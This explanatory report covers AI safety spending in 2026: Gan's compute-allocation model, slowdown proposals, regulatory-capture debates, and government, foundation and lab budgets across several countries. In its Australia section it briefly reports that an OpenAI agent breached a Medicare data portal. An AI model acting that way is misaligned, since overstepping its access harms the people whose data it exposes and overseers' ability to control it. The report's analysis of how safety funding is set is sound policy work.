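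Jones's proposed tax on AI chips would raise money without anyone having to classify a company's research. If companies bought $300 billion of chips in a year, a 1 per cent tax would raise $3 billion, more than the nearly $1.8 billion that the main charitable funders may give in 2026. The government would then have to choose which research to support. The tax would also make companies' own safety work more expensive unless they could claim a refund for it.

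### Buying time for safety work

Other proposals would slow AI development so that safety work could catch up. On 28 July 2026 employees of frontier companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Their central request was for these tools, not for an immediate slowdown or a minimum level of safety spending. Willison (2026) reports 1,324 signatories, including Dario Amodei, Ilya Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter.

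In September, Amodei argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He wanted evaluators inside every frontier company, then common standards among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with other governments.

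On 30 November Amodei outlined possible legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally, and the government could block models that failed independent tests. A company might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* reports that Amodei still opposes a full pause, which he considers infeasible and undesirable. Congressman Greg Casar replied that the country should ban AI too powerful for people to control.

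Amodei says Anthropic has already delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. It has also moved some staff from development to alignment, security and safeguards, and plans to move 100 more, according to Digi24's *Fondatorul Anthropic vrea o lege care să limiteze capacitatea modelelor avansate*. Those 100 are about 2 per cent of its staff. The delay makes time for safety work but, unlike the transfers, does not commit anyone to it.

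### How extra safety compute lowers the risk in Gan's model

Gan's model of safety spending follows one company through the takeoff period. At full speed, the company uses 50 per cent of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and 45 per cent to serve customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. The danger in any month is

λ = (h + k × pace) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having a model of a given ability in use, and k × pace is the danger of training a more capable one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both. If s is safety's share of compute, each month adds this amount to S:

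0.086 × (½ + ½ × √(s / 5%))

Devoting 5 per cent of compute to safety for a year adds about 1.03 units of knowledge, which cuts the danger at every later stage to 36 per cent of what it would be without that knowledge. Devoting 20 per cent adds 1.55 units and cuts the danger to 21 per cent, so four times the compute produces only one and a half times the knowledge.

Half of the learning at the 5 per cent share is assumed to need no dedicated compute, because the company also learns from the models it already runs. Amodei's extra time could therefore help even without more compute for safety. But a slower company also runs dangerous models for longer, so delay reduces the total risk only if people learn fast enough.

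The table compares ways of moving compute from customers to safety while capability research keeps its 50 per cent.

| Safety's share of compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout | 75% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% at first, then 5% | 52.1% |
| Over a third at first, falling in steps to 5% | 51.0% |

Under each of the last three rules, customers lose 11.5 per cent of the value of the services they would have received during the takeoff period. Under the constant 14.8 per cent share, customers lose about 22 per cent of their compute, but the model assumes that each unit they lose is worth less than the average unit they use.

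Early spending works better because knowledge gained at the start reduces the danger at every later stage, and three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of the rise in capability. Customers also lose less at the start, when the company has fewer chips and weaker models. The early period is still long enough for research, since capability takes about 15 of the 18 months to reach its halfway point. Under the two-stage rule, the higher safety share lasts about a year.

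The AI Futures Project's plan to start at 5 per cent and increase later can be reconciled with this result if companies try out the smaller share before the takeoff period begins, as the group recommends. Its members' median forecasts for the start of takeoff range from 2027 to 2030, so a late trial could use up the most valuable months.

If the risk starts at 25 per cent, the same approach lowers it to about 14 per cent. In both cases it removes nearly half of the total hazard, which is the monthly danger added up over the whole period.

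These are conditional scenarios, not forecasts. The 75 per cent comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which stressed its uncertainty and chose the number for illustration. In the same example, strict limits on risk could reduce it to 40 per cent. Gan treated those limits as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research to match, so the model is not independent evidence that such research works. Gan also assumed that the danger ends with the takeoff period. In one test where the danger continued, a constant rule at the same cost to customers left the chance of catastrophe above 99 per cent.

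### Who should give up the compute

Moving compute to safety from capability research delays new capabilities, which gives researchers more time to learn before each one arrives, whereas moving it from customers leaves that timetable unchanged. In Gan's main comparison, a unit of compute taken from capability research therefore lowers the hazard 25 per cent more than a unit taken from customers. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the chips that capability research will release when the takeoff period ends.

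Which source of compute involves the smaller loss depends on how many of those chips customers can use. If they can use all of them at once, finishing sooner is valuable, and customers should give up the compute. If they can use no more than their original 45 per cent, capability research should give up some too. For a loss of 11.5 per cent of services, the better choice changes when customers can use 63.5 per cent of all compute. A larger safety programme strengthens the case for slowing research, because customers lose more from each further cut.

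Where the extra safety compute should come from also depends on how the company divides its compute now. When capability research already takes more than 64 per cent, a small cut to it causes little delay, so the compute should come from research, however much customers can use. Anthropic's stock-market filing suggests that its research share is above that level, so Gan would take the compute from capability research there. OpenAI spent about half of its compute budget on research and development in 2025, so it might be better to take the compute from customers there.

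When several companies develop AI, reserving a share of compute for safety reduces risk much less than limiting the speed of capability research. In Gan's model of three labs, requiring each to use 25 per cent of its compute for safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 53.6 per cent, while a common limit on capability research lowers it to 4.1 per cent. But by Gan's equation, that limit would leave less than 0.1 per cent of compute for capability research, so it would be close to a pause, which Amodei rejects.

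### Research that also makes AI more capable

Safety research can speed up AI development. The AI Futures Project assumes that its 25 per cent safety share would advance capability as much as devoting another 5 per cent of compute to capability research. That would double the effective research effort under its plan and, by Gan's equation, shorten the takeoff period from 33 months to about 28.

Companies could also widen the range of work they count as "safety", as OpenAI did with its 20 per cent pledge. To address this, the AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the code and results of everything they do with the reserved compute. A company that used this compute for capability research would then fund the research alone but share the results with its competitors. Auditors would mainly have to check that the company had published the work, which is easier than judging the work's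 purpose.

Publication could lead a company to keep its newest code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make the research less informative about the models that most need study. The group would allow companies to withhold some code, such as code that reveals a model's design, and let researchers ask auditors for further exceptions. As auditors grant more exceptions, they have to rely more on their own judgement of what counts as safety.

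A larger minimum is easier to enforce, because an audit error of about 6 per cent exceeds a 5 per cent minimum but is only about a quarter of a 25 per cent minimum. Neither publication nor an audit guarantees useful research, since a company could meet its quota with large, harmless experiments that produce no new knowledge. A regulator would therefore also need to examine the results.

### Rivals abroad

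An American rule would not bind Chinese companies. In Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*, Sacks says that China would "race ahead" if American companies paused all development. This objection applies mainly to limits on capability research. In Gan's model, moving compute from customers to safety does not delay capabilities. But the model leaves out that a real company would earn less and might buy fewer chips later, which could weaken it.

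The AI Futures Project estimates that American models are four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. It thinks China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn from American models and methods. The United States could therefore slow down for a while and speed up again if China came close. Poor security strengthens this argument, since China might steal whatever American companies rushed to build.

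By the calculations above, the group's own plan would lengthen the takeoff period by 10 to 15 months, so a year may not be enough. The government would also need good information about Chinese progress to know when to speed up. An agreement with China would allow more time, but each side would want proof that the other was complying, and Fist and colleagues say the technology for checking how a data centre uses its chips is still immature.

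*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials who fear falling behind in a race might accept a more than 10 per cent chance of losing control. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing makes a country's opponents more likely to race too. If so, the two-firm example is misleading for countries, because it assumes that one side's choice does not influence the other's.

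### The charge of regulatory capture

In September Sacks told Amodei and Sam Altman to "go ahead" and slow down, because Anthropic and OpenAI set the pace and need nobody's permission. If they refused, he said, their proposals would look like another attempt at regulatory capture, in which an industry turns regulation to its own advantage. He also accused them of wanting to suspend competition law so that they could form a cartel.

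Sacks is right that the two companies can do something alone, as their recent delays show. But in Gan's model, when one lab slows down, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. An agreement between the two leaders would achieve more. Amodei says some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support, so the companies may need the government's permission for such an agreement.

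The motives of the people proposing a rule matter less than its effects. *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) judges that Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe their warnings, but a sincere proposal can still protect the company that makes it. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that only rich, established companies could bear the burden of new rules. It also questions the independence of the evaluators, and reports that Anthropic will pay one of them, the consultancy Accenture, $1 billion over five years. A government could weaken that financial tie by choosing the evaluators itself and paying them from fees charged to the companies.

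A minimum share would apply equally to every company, so one with a tenth of another's compute would have to do a tenth as much safety research. The AI Futures Project points out that officials could not easily use such a rule to punish a company they disliked. Fist and colleagues similarly want rules that neither put cautious companies at a disadvantage nor concentrate power in a few firms.

The 70 per cent minimum for customers would be much harder on newcomers. A company that plans to sell nothing at first, such as Safe Superintelligence, could not meet it. Regulators could exempt companies with little compute, as long as the exemption ended before a company had enough compute to build a dangerous model.

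## How the sums compare across countries, companies and aims

Governments, foundations and frontier labs will probably spend between $2 billion and $7 billion on AI safety in 2026. The range is wide mainly because Anthropic is the only frontier lab that has published enough for outsiders to estimate its spending. Even $7 billion is less than 1 per cent of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest this year. Governments provide well under a tenth of the safety money. Most of their share pays for testing and for defences against biological and cyber attacks, while private money supports most of the work on alignment.

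### Canada

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years. According to the Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), this was part of a C$2.4 billion package to help researchers and businesses develop and adopt AI, so about 2 per cent of the package went to safety. The institute shares the initials CAISI with the American testing office but spends more of its money on research. The National Research Council carries out projects the government requests, on subjects such as cyber security. CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds scientists in many countries, received C$27 million to run an independent programme.

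That programme awarded C$2.4 million to 12 projects in its first year (Davidson, 2026, *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada*). New programmes often start slowly, but spreading the C$27 million commitment evenly over five years would have put 2025 spending at C$5.4 million, more than twice the real figure.

CIFAR's programme covers bias, deepfakes, cyber-attacks, unreliable answers and loss of human control. *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the plan was to start with known and emerging risks rather than the possible threat to humanity's survival from a far more intelligent AI. The early projects fit that plan. One helps civil society groups detect coordinated disinformation, and another designs safeguards for vulnerable people who use companion chatbots.

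In February 2026 CIFAR committed C$1 million to the British-led Alignment Project. Four Canadian teams will each receive C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). One team, led by Bei Jiang at the University of Alberta, studies failures that are too rare for ordinary tests to find. If a model passes n independent tests without failing, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model gives dangerous instructions less than once in a million requests, they would need about three million tests without a failure. Jiang wants to use statistical tools designed for rare events, similar to those engineers use to estimate the chance of a flood larger than any on record.

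In its national AI strategy of June 2026, Canada promised the safety institute C$50 million for "transparent evaluations of AI models", according to Baker McKenzie. The institute shares a package of over C$200 million with Canada's three national AI institutes (McLauchlan, 2026, *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy*). The strategy's initial funding was C$2.7 billion, so the safety institute's share was again about 2 per cent.

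Canada's largest safety commitment goes to LawZero, a non-profit in Montréal, rather than to the institute. In September 2026 Canada promised LawZero C$150 million and Germany promised it €100 million, according to Gowling WLG's *Investing In Intelligence* (2026). Together that is about $223 million, more than Coefficient Giving's record grant to Resolution. Yoshua Bengio founded LawZero in 2025 to build what he calls a Scientist AI, which would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. It could estimate how likely another AI's next action is to cause harm, and block the action if the risk is too high.

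This approach gives the AI no goals, which avoids the problem of giving it the right ones. But someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by asking it which action would best achieve a goal and then carrying out the answer. LawZero also has to compete with companies whose customers want agents. Canada is investing up to C$1.6 billion in the AI developer Cohere, more than ten times what it has promised LawZero.

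### Australia

Australia's AI Safety Institute has A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26 and A$7.9 million a year after that, according to Parliament of Australia's *Table Request from Canavan to Secretary DISR*. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* reports that the first year's budget was A$3.5 million. That leaves an average of almost A$8.8 million a year for the next three years, so the permanent annual budget would be about a tenth lower than that average.

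David Pocock, an independent senator, complained that the institute had much less money than its British and Canadian counterparts. Tim Ayres, the industry minister, replied that it was only one part of the national AI plan and would grow stronger over time. IDM's *Australia just outlined more ‘AI safety’ priorities* argues that the budget is too small for the institute's work, which includes testing models and coordinating policy across government. *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference*, an MP's article in Pearls and Irritations, proposes up to A$100 million a year, about 13 times the present average. One of the MP's reasons is that Australia could become a leader in a fast-growing industry.

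The institute may soon have a larger role. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. In November the government announced plans for a regulator that could fine AI companies for refusing independent checks of their models, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The institute would carry out the checks with legal backing that British testers lack, but its original budget was for a body that only gives advice. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the skilled staff would come from.

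### The European Union and Asia

The European Union has put more emphasis on law. Its AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for companies that make general-purpose models. EU research programmes also fund work on trustworthy AI, but often in projects also meant to make AI more useful, so it is hard to work out how much is spent on safety.

Japan, South Korea and Singapore each established an AI safety institute within an existing organisation in 2024. Japan's is in a government technology agency, South Korea's in a national research institute and Singapore's in a university. Much of their cost may therefore appear in the host organisations' accounts. China created a counterpart in 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association, as a network of existing universities, laboratories and policy institutes. The table below omits all four countries because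 there is no dependable yearly figure for safety alone in any of them.

### The main programmes side by side

The table uses round exchange rates of $1.33 to the pound, $1.15 to the euro, $0.72 to the Canadian dollar and $0.70 to the Australian dollar. An asterisk marks a sum with no stated period, which the table spreads over four years.

| Programme | Who pays | Main aim | Announced sum | Per year | Status |
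|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | Britain | Testing and research | £60 million a year | $80 million | Budgeted |
| Increase for the same institute | Britain | Testing and research | £120 million* | $40 million | Promised |
| Biological and cyber defences | Britain | Resilience | £295 million* | $98 million | Promised |
| National Agentic Security Unit | Britain | Response to rogue agents | £40 million* | $13 million | Promised |
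| Safeguarded AI | Britain | Proofs of safety, now mostly cyber security | £59 million over four years | $20 million | Promised |
| Alignment Project | Governments, companies and charities | Alignment and AI control | £27 million, one round | $36 million | Awarded |
| CAISI | United States | Testing | $10 million a year | $10 million | Budgeted |
| Canadian AI Safety Institute | Canada | Research and testing | C$50 million over five years | $7 million | Promised |
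| Evaluations by the same institute | Canada | Testing | C$50 million* | $9 million | Promised |
| LawZero | Canada and Germany | Alignment and AI control | C$150 million and €100 million* | $56 million | Promised |
| Australian AI Safety Institute | Australia | Testing and advice | A$29.8 million over four years | $5 million | Budgeted |
| Coefficient Giving's AI grants | Mainly one family | Technical safety, security and building up the field | Over $1 billion in 2026 | Over $1 billion | Expected commitments |
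| OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | OpenAI Foundation | Resilience and model safety | Over $130 million | Over $130 million | Announced, not final |
| Anthropic's safety compute | Anthropic | Alignment, interpretability and tests | 6% of research compute in one week | $0.9–1.6 billion | Estimated spending |

Only Anthropic's row shows actual spending, and that figure is an estimate. The other rows show promises, budgets or awards. Government budgets can overstate what agencies spend. In 2025, for example, NIST committed only three-quarters of its AI funding.

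Before the October increase, Britain's institute received about $1.15 a year per resident. The original Canadian and Australian budgets each come to a little under 20 cents per resident, and CAISI's comes to 3 cents. But testing a model costs about the same for a small country as for a large one, so the total budget matters more than the amount per resident. A $5 million institute can afford few specialists at the salaries frontier labs pay, but it could still do useful work by concentrating on one subject and exchanging results with other institutes.

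### A range for the world total

| Source of money, 2026 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | $0.12 billion | $0.50 billion |
| Foundations | $1.37 billion | $1.78 billion |
| Frontier labs | $0.93 billion | $4.57 billion |
| **Total** | **$2.4 billion** | **$6.9 billion** |

The low figure for governments covers the five programmes with a government budget and a stated period: the British, American, Canadian and Australian testing bodies and Safeguarded AI. The high figure adds the other government programmes in the table and the Alignment Project, which brings the total to $374 million, and then a guess of about $125 million for the European Union, the Asian countries and American agencies such as DARPA. The Alignment Project's money includes a small amount from companies and charities.

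The high figure for foundations is the total of the estimates for the main charitable funders. The low figure still includes Coefficient's $1 billion, but only what Longview Philanthropy and Manifund gave in the first half of the year and the $130 million that the OpenAI Foundation has announced. It rests on the assumption that Macroscopic Ventures and Schmidt Sciences give no more than in 2025, and it includes the bottom of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's planned range. It omits Lightcone Commons, whose backers already appear elsewhere.

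The low figure for frontier labs covers only Anthropic. It is the 6 per cent share applied to low estimates of the company's research compute, assuming that the fourth quarter matches the third. The high figure is the sum of $1.57 billion for Anthropic, based on higher estimates, and $1.5 billion each for OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The $1.5 billion for OpenAI is an illustrative figure. Greg Brockman, the company's president, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). If half of that went to research, as in 2025, and safety received 6 per cent of the research half, as at Anthropic, safety would receive $1.5 billion. A 1 per cent share would be $250 million. Epoch AI is unsure whether Google DeepMind had more compute than OpenAI at the end of 2025, so the two are treated as equal in the high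 figure.

Foundations will pay some of their 2026 grants in later years. If they pay half of each year's commitments that year and half the next, they will pay about $1 billion in 2026, with roughly $0.7 billion coming from 2026 commitments, on the low estimate, and $0.3 billion from 2025 commitments. The low total would then fall to about $2 billion.

The high figure could also be too low, because it omits wages at the labs and everything spent by Meta and xAI. If a tenth of Anthropic's 5,300 employees worked on safety at a cost of $1 million each, that would add about half a billion dollars. Neither total includes OpenAI's $1 billion in subsidised cyber security tools, whose real cost is unknown. Both also exclude the money investors have put into Safe Superintelligence, which also pays for capability research.

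### Safety spending beside spending on AI

Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft expect their capital spending, which pays for lasting assets such as buildings and chips, to total $720–740 billion in 2026 (Fitzgerald, *Follow the CAPEX*, 2026). Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion and Microsoft about $170 billion (Chittum, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*, 2026). *AI capex boom* (Business Standard, 2026) puts the four companies' total closer to $750 billion and describes it as AI-related, although Amazon's spending also covers warehouses and delivery.

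World spending on AI safety is between 0.3 and 1 per cent of that investment. In the third quarter the four companies invested over $210 billion, or about $2.3 billion a day. At that rate, they invest as much in one to three days as the world spends on AI safety in a year.

The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because a data centre lasts for years while a researcher's annual salary pays for one year's work. If the equipment lasts five years on average, the $730 billion investment costs $146 billion a year, and safety spending is between 1.6 and 4.7 per cent of that. Both percentages also combine spending on very different kinds of work. An early-warning system for new pathogens, for example, needs laboratories and nurses, and the right budget for it depends little on how many chips companies such as Microsoft buy.

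The labs' compute bills are a closer comparison, since safety research competes with other work for the same chips. Anthropic's bill is nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million for all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. OpenAI's $50 billion for 2026 comes to $137 million a day, more than the five government programmes in the low estimate receive in a year. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their compute from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so adding the labs' bills to those companies' capital spending would count some machines twice.

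Jones recommends that the United States spend at least 1 per cent of its GDP, more than $310 billion a year, on protection from AI. That is between 45 and 130 times the estimated world total, though his figure would be much lower, or even zero, if his model included the full cost of the spending. Epoch AI expects companies' capital spending on AI worldwide to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which is about 3 per cent of American GDP and three times Jones's minimum.

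Safety spending may be growing faster than investment. The four companies' capital spending in the third quarter was 84 per cent higher than a year earlier, while foundations are expected to commit two and a half to more than three times as much in 2026 as in 2025. But until October, Britain planned to cut its institute's annual budget, and CAISI's budget has stayed at $10 million for three years. The growth comes mainly from private donors, who can stop giving at any time.

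### What the money is for

The next table sorts the $374 million from the main table by aim, leaving out the purely private programmes. It moves CIFAR's C$27 million, spread over five years, out of the Canadian institute's row. It counts Safeguarded AI as resilience because the programme turned to cyber security.

| Aim | Per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, with the institutes' own research | $147 million | 39% |
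| Resilience to biological and cyber attacks | $118 million | 31% |
| Alignment and AI control | $92 million | 25% |
| Response to rogue agents | $13 million | 4% |
| Everyday harms, mixed with other risks | $4 million | 1% |

The shares depend heavily on a few decisions. Without LawZero, alignment and control would receive 11 per cent. If Britain spent its biological and cyber money over two years instead of four, resilience would become the largest category. The testing institutes also do some alignment and control research, and their tests cover both misuse and loss of control.

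Private funding is more focused on alignment and AI control. Anthropic uses its safety compute for alignment, interpretability and tests, and several of Coefficient's largest grants support alignment or control. Neither publishes a full breakdown by aim. If only a third of the low estimate for foundations and labs went to alignment and control, they would have received about $770 million, more than eight times what the government table shows.

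The 1 per cent for everyday harms leaves out the work of privacy regulators, consumer agencies and labour inspectors, who deal with many of the same problems without calling it AI safety. Australia's ministers recently listed privacy reform, safety at work and surveillance pricing (using personal data to set each customer's price) among their AI safety priorities. IDM objects that most of these were old policies the government had neglected. If Australia counted its privacy regulator's budget as AI safety, its reported safety spending would rise, but people would be no better protected.

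### Why governments divide it this way

Perceived likelihood partly explains how the money is divided. Experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel consider a smaller AI disaster far more likely than one that kills a tenth of humanity. Biological and cyber defences could help against both. In the Quinnipiac poll, Americans also worried more about people misusing AI than about AI agents acting on their own. But bias, fraud and false answers are already happening, so a budget based only on likelihood would give everyday harms much more than 1 per cent, unless ministers thought existing regulators were dealing with them adequately.

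Testing has an advantage because its results are easy to measure. An institute can report how long its experts took to defeat a model's safeguards, a figure that ministers can cite in parliament. Cyber defence also produces figures, such as the number of flaws repaired, but an alignment project may have no results to report for years. Ease of measurement does not explain Britain's £165 million for biological defences, however, because it is hard to show that a vaccine programme has prevented an attack.

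The spending seems easier to explain by what each government can act on. Britain, Canada and Australia do not control the American companies that train most frontier models, but they can protect their own hospitals, power grids and computer systems. They can also learn something about foreign companies' models by testing them. Paying for alignment research is less certain to protect their citizens, because a foreign company has to adopt the results.

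Recent attacks also affect what governments do. On 22 October 2026 governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, according to AFP. Britain announced its security package two days later. Officials had presumably prepared most of it for the Budget, but the shutdowns made cyber defence easy to justify. In December Canada gave its safety institute C$2 million for cyber defence research while dealing with an apparent attack on a federal export system, which affected about 125,000 documents, according to HeadTopics' *Solomon announces $2M for AI cybersecurity defence*.

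This explanation doesn't fit the United States well. The US government has legal authority over most frontier labs, so it could do more than any other government to reduce the risk at its source, yet its testing office has an eighth of the British institute's original budget. The Trump administration's fear of losing a race with China explains more of that choice than any limit on the government's power.

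LawZero is an exception. Canada and Germany cannot order OpenAI to change how it trains its models, but they can fund LawZero's attempt to build a safer kind of AI. Canada had a particular reason to choose this project because Bengio and his colleagues already worked in Montréal. A government without such researchers would find it harder to spend the same money well on a similar project, and could more easily buy cyber defences from companies that already sell them.
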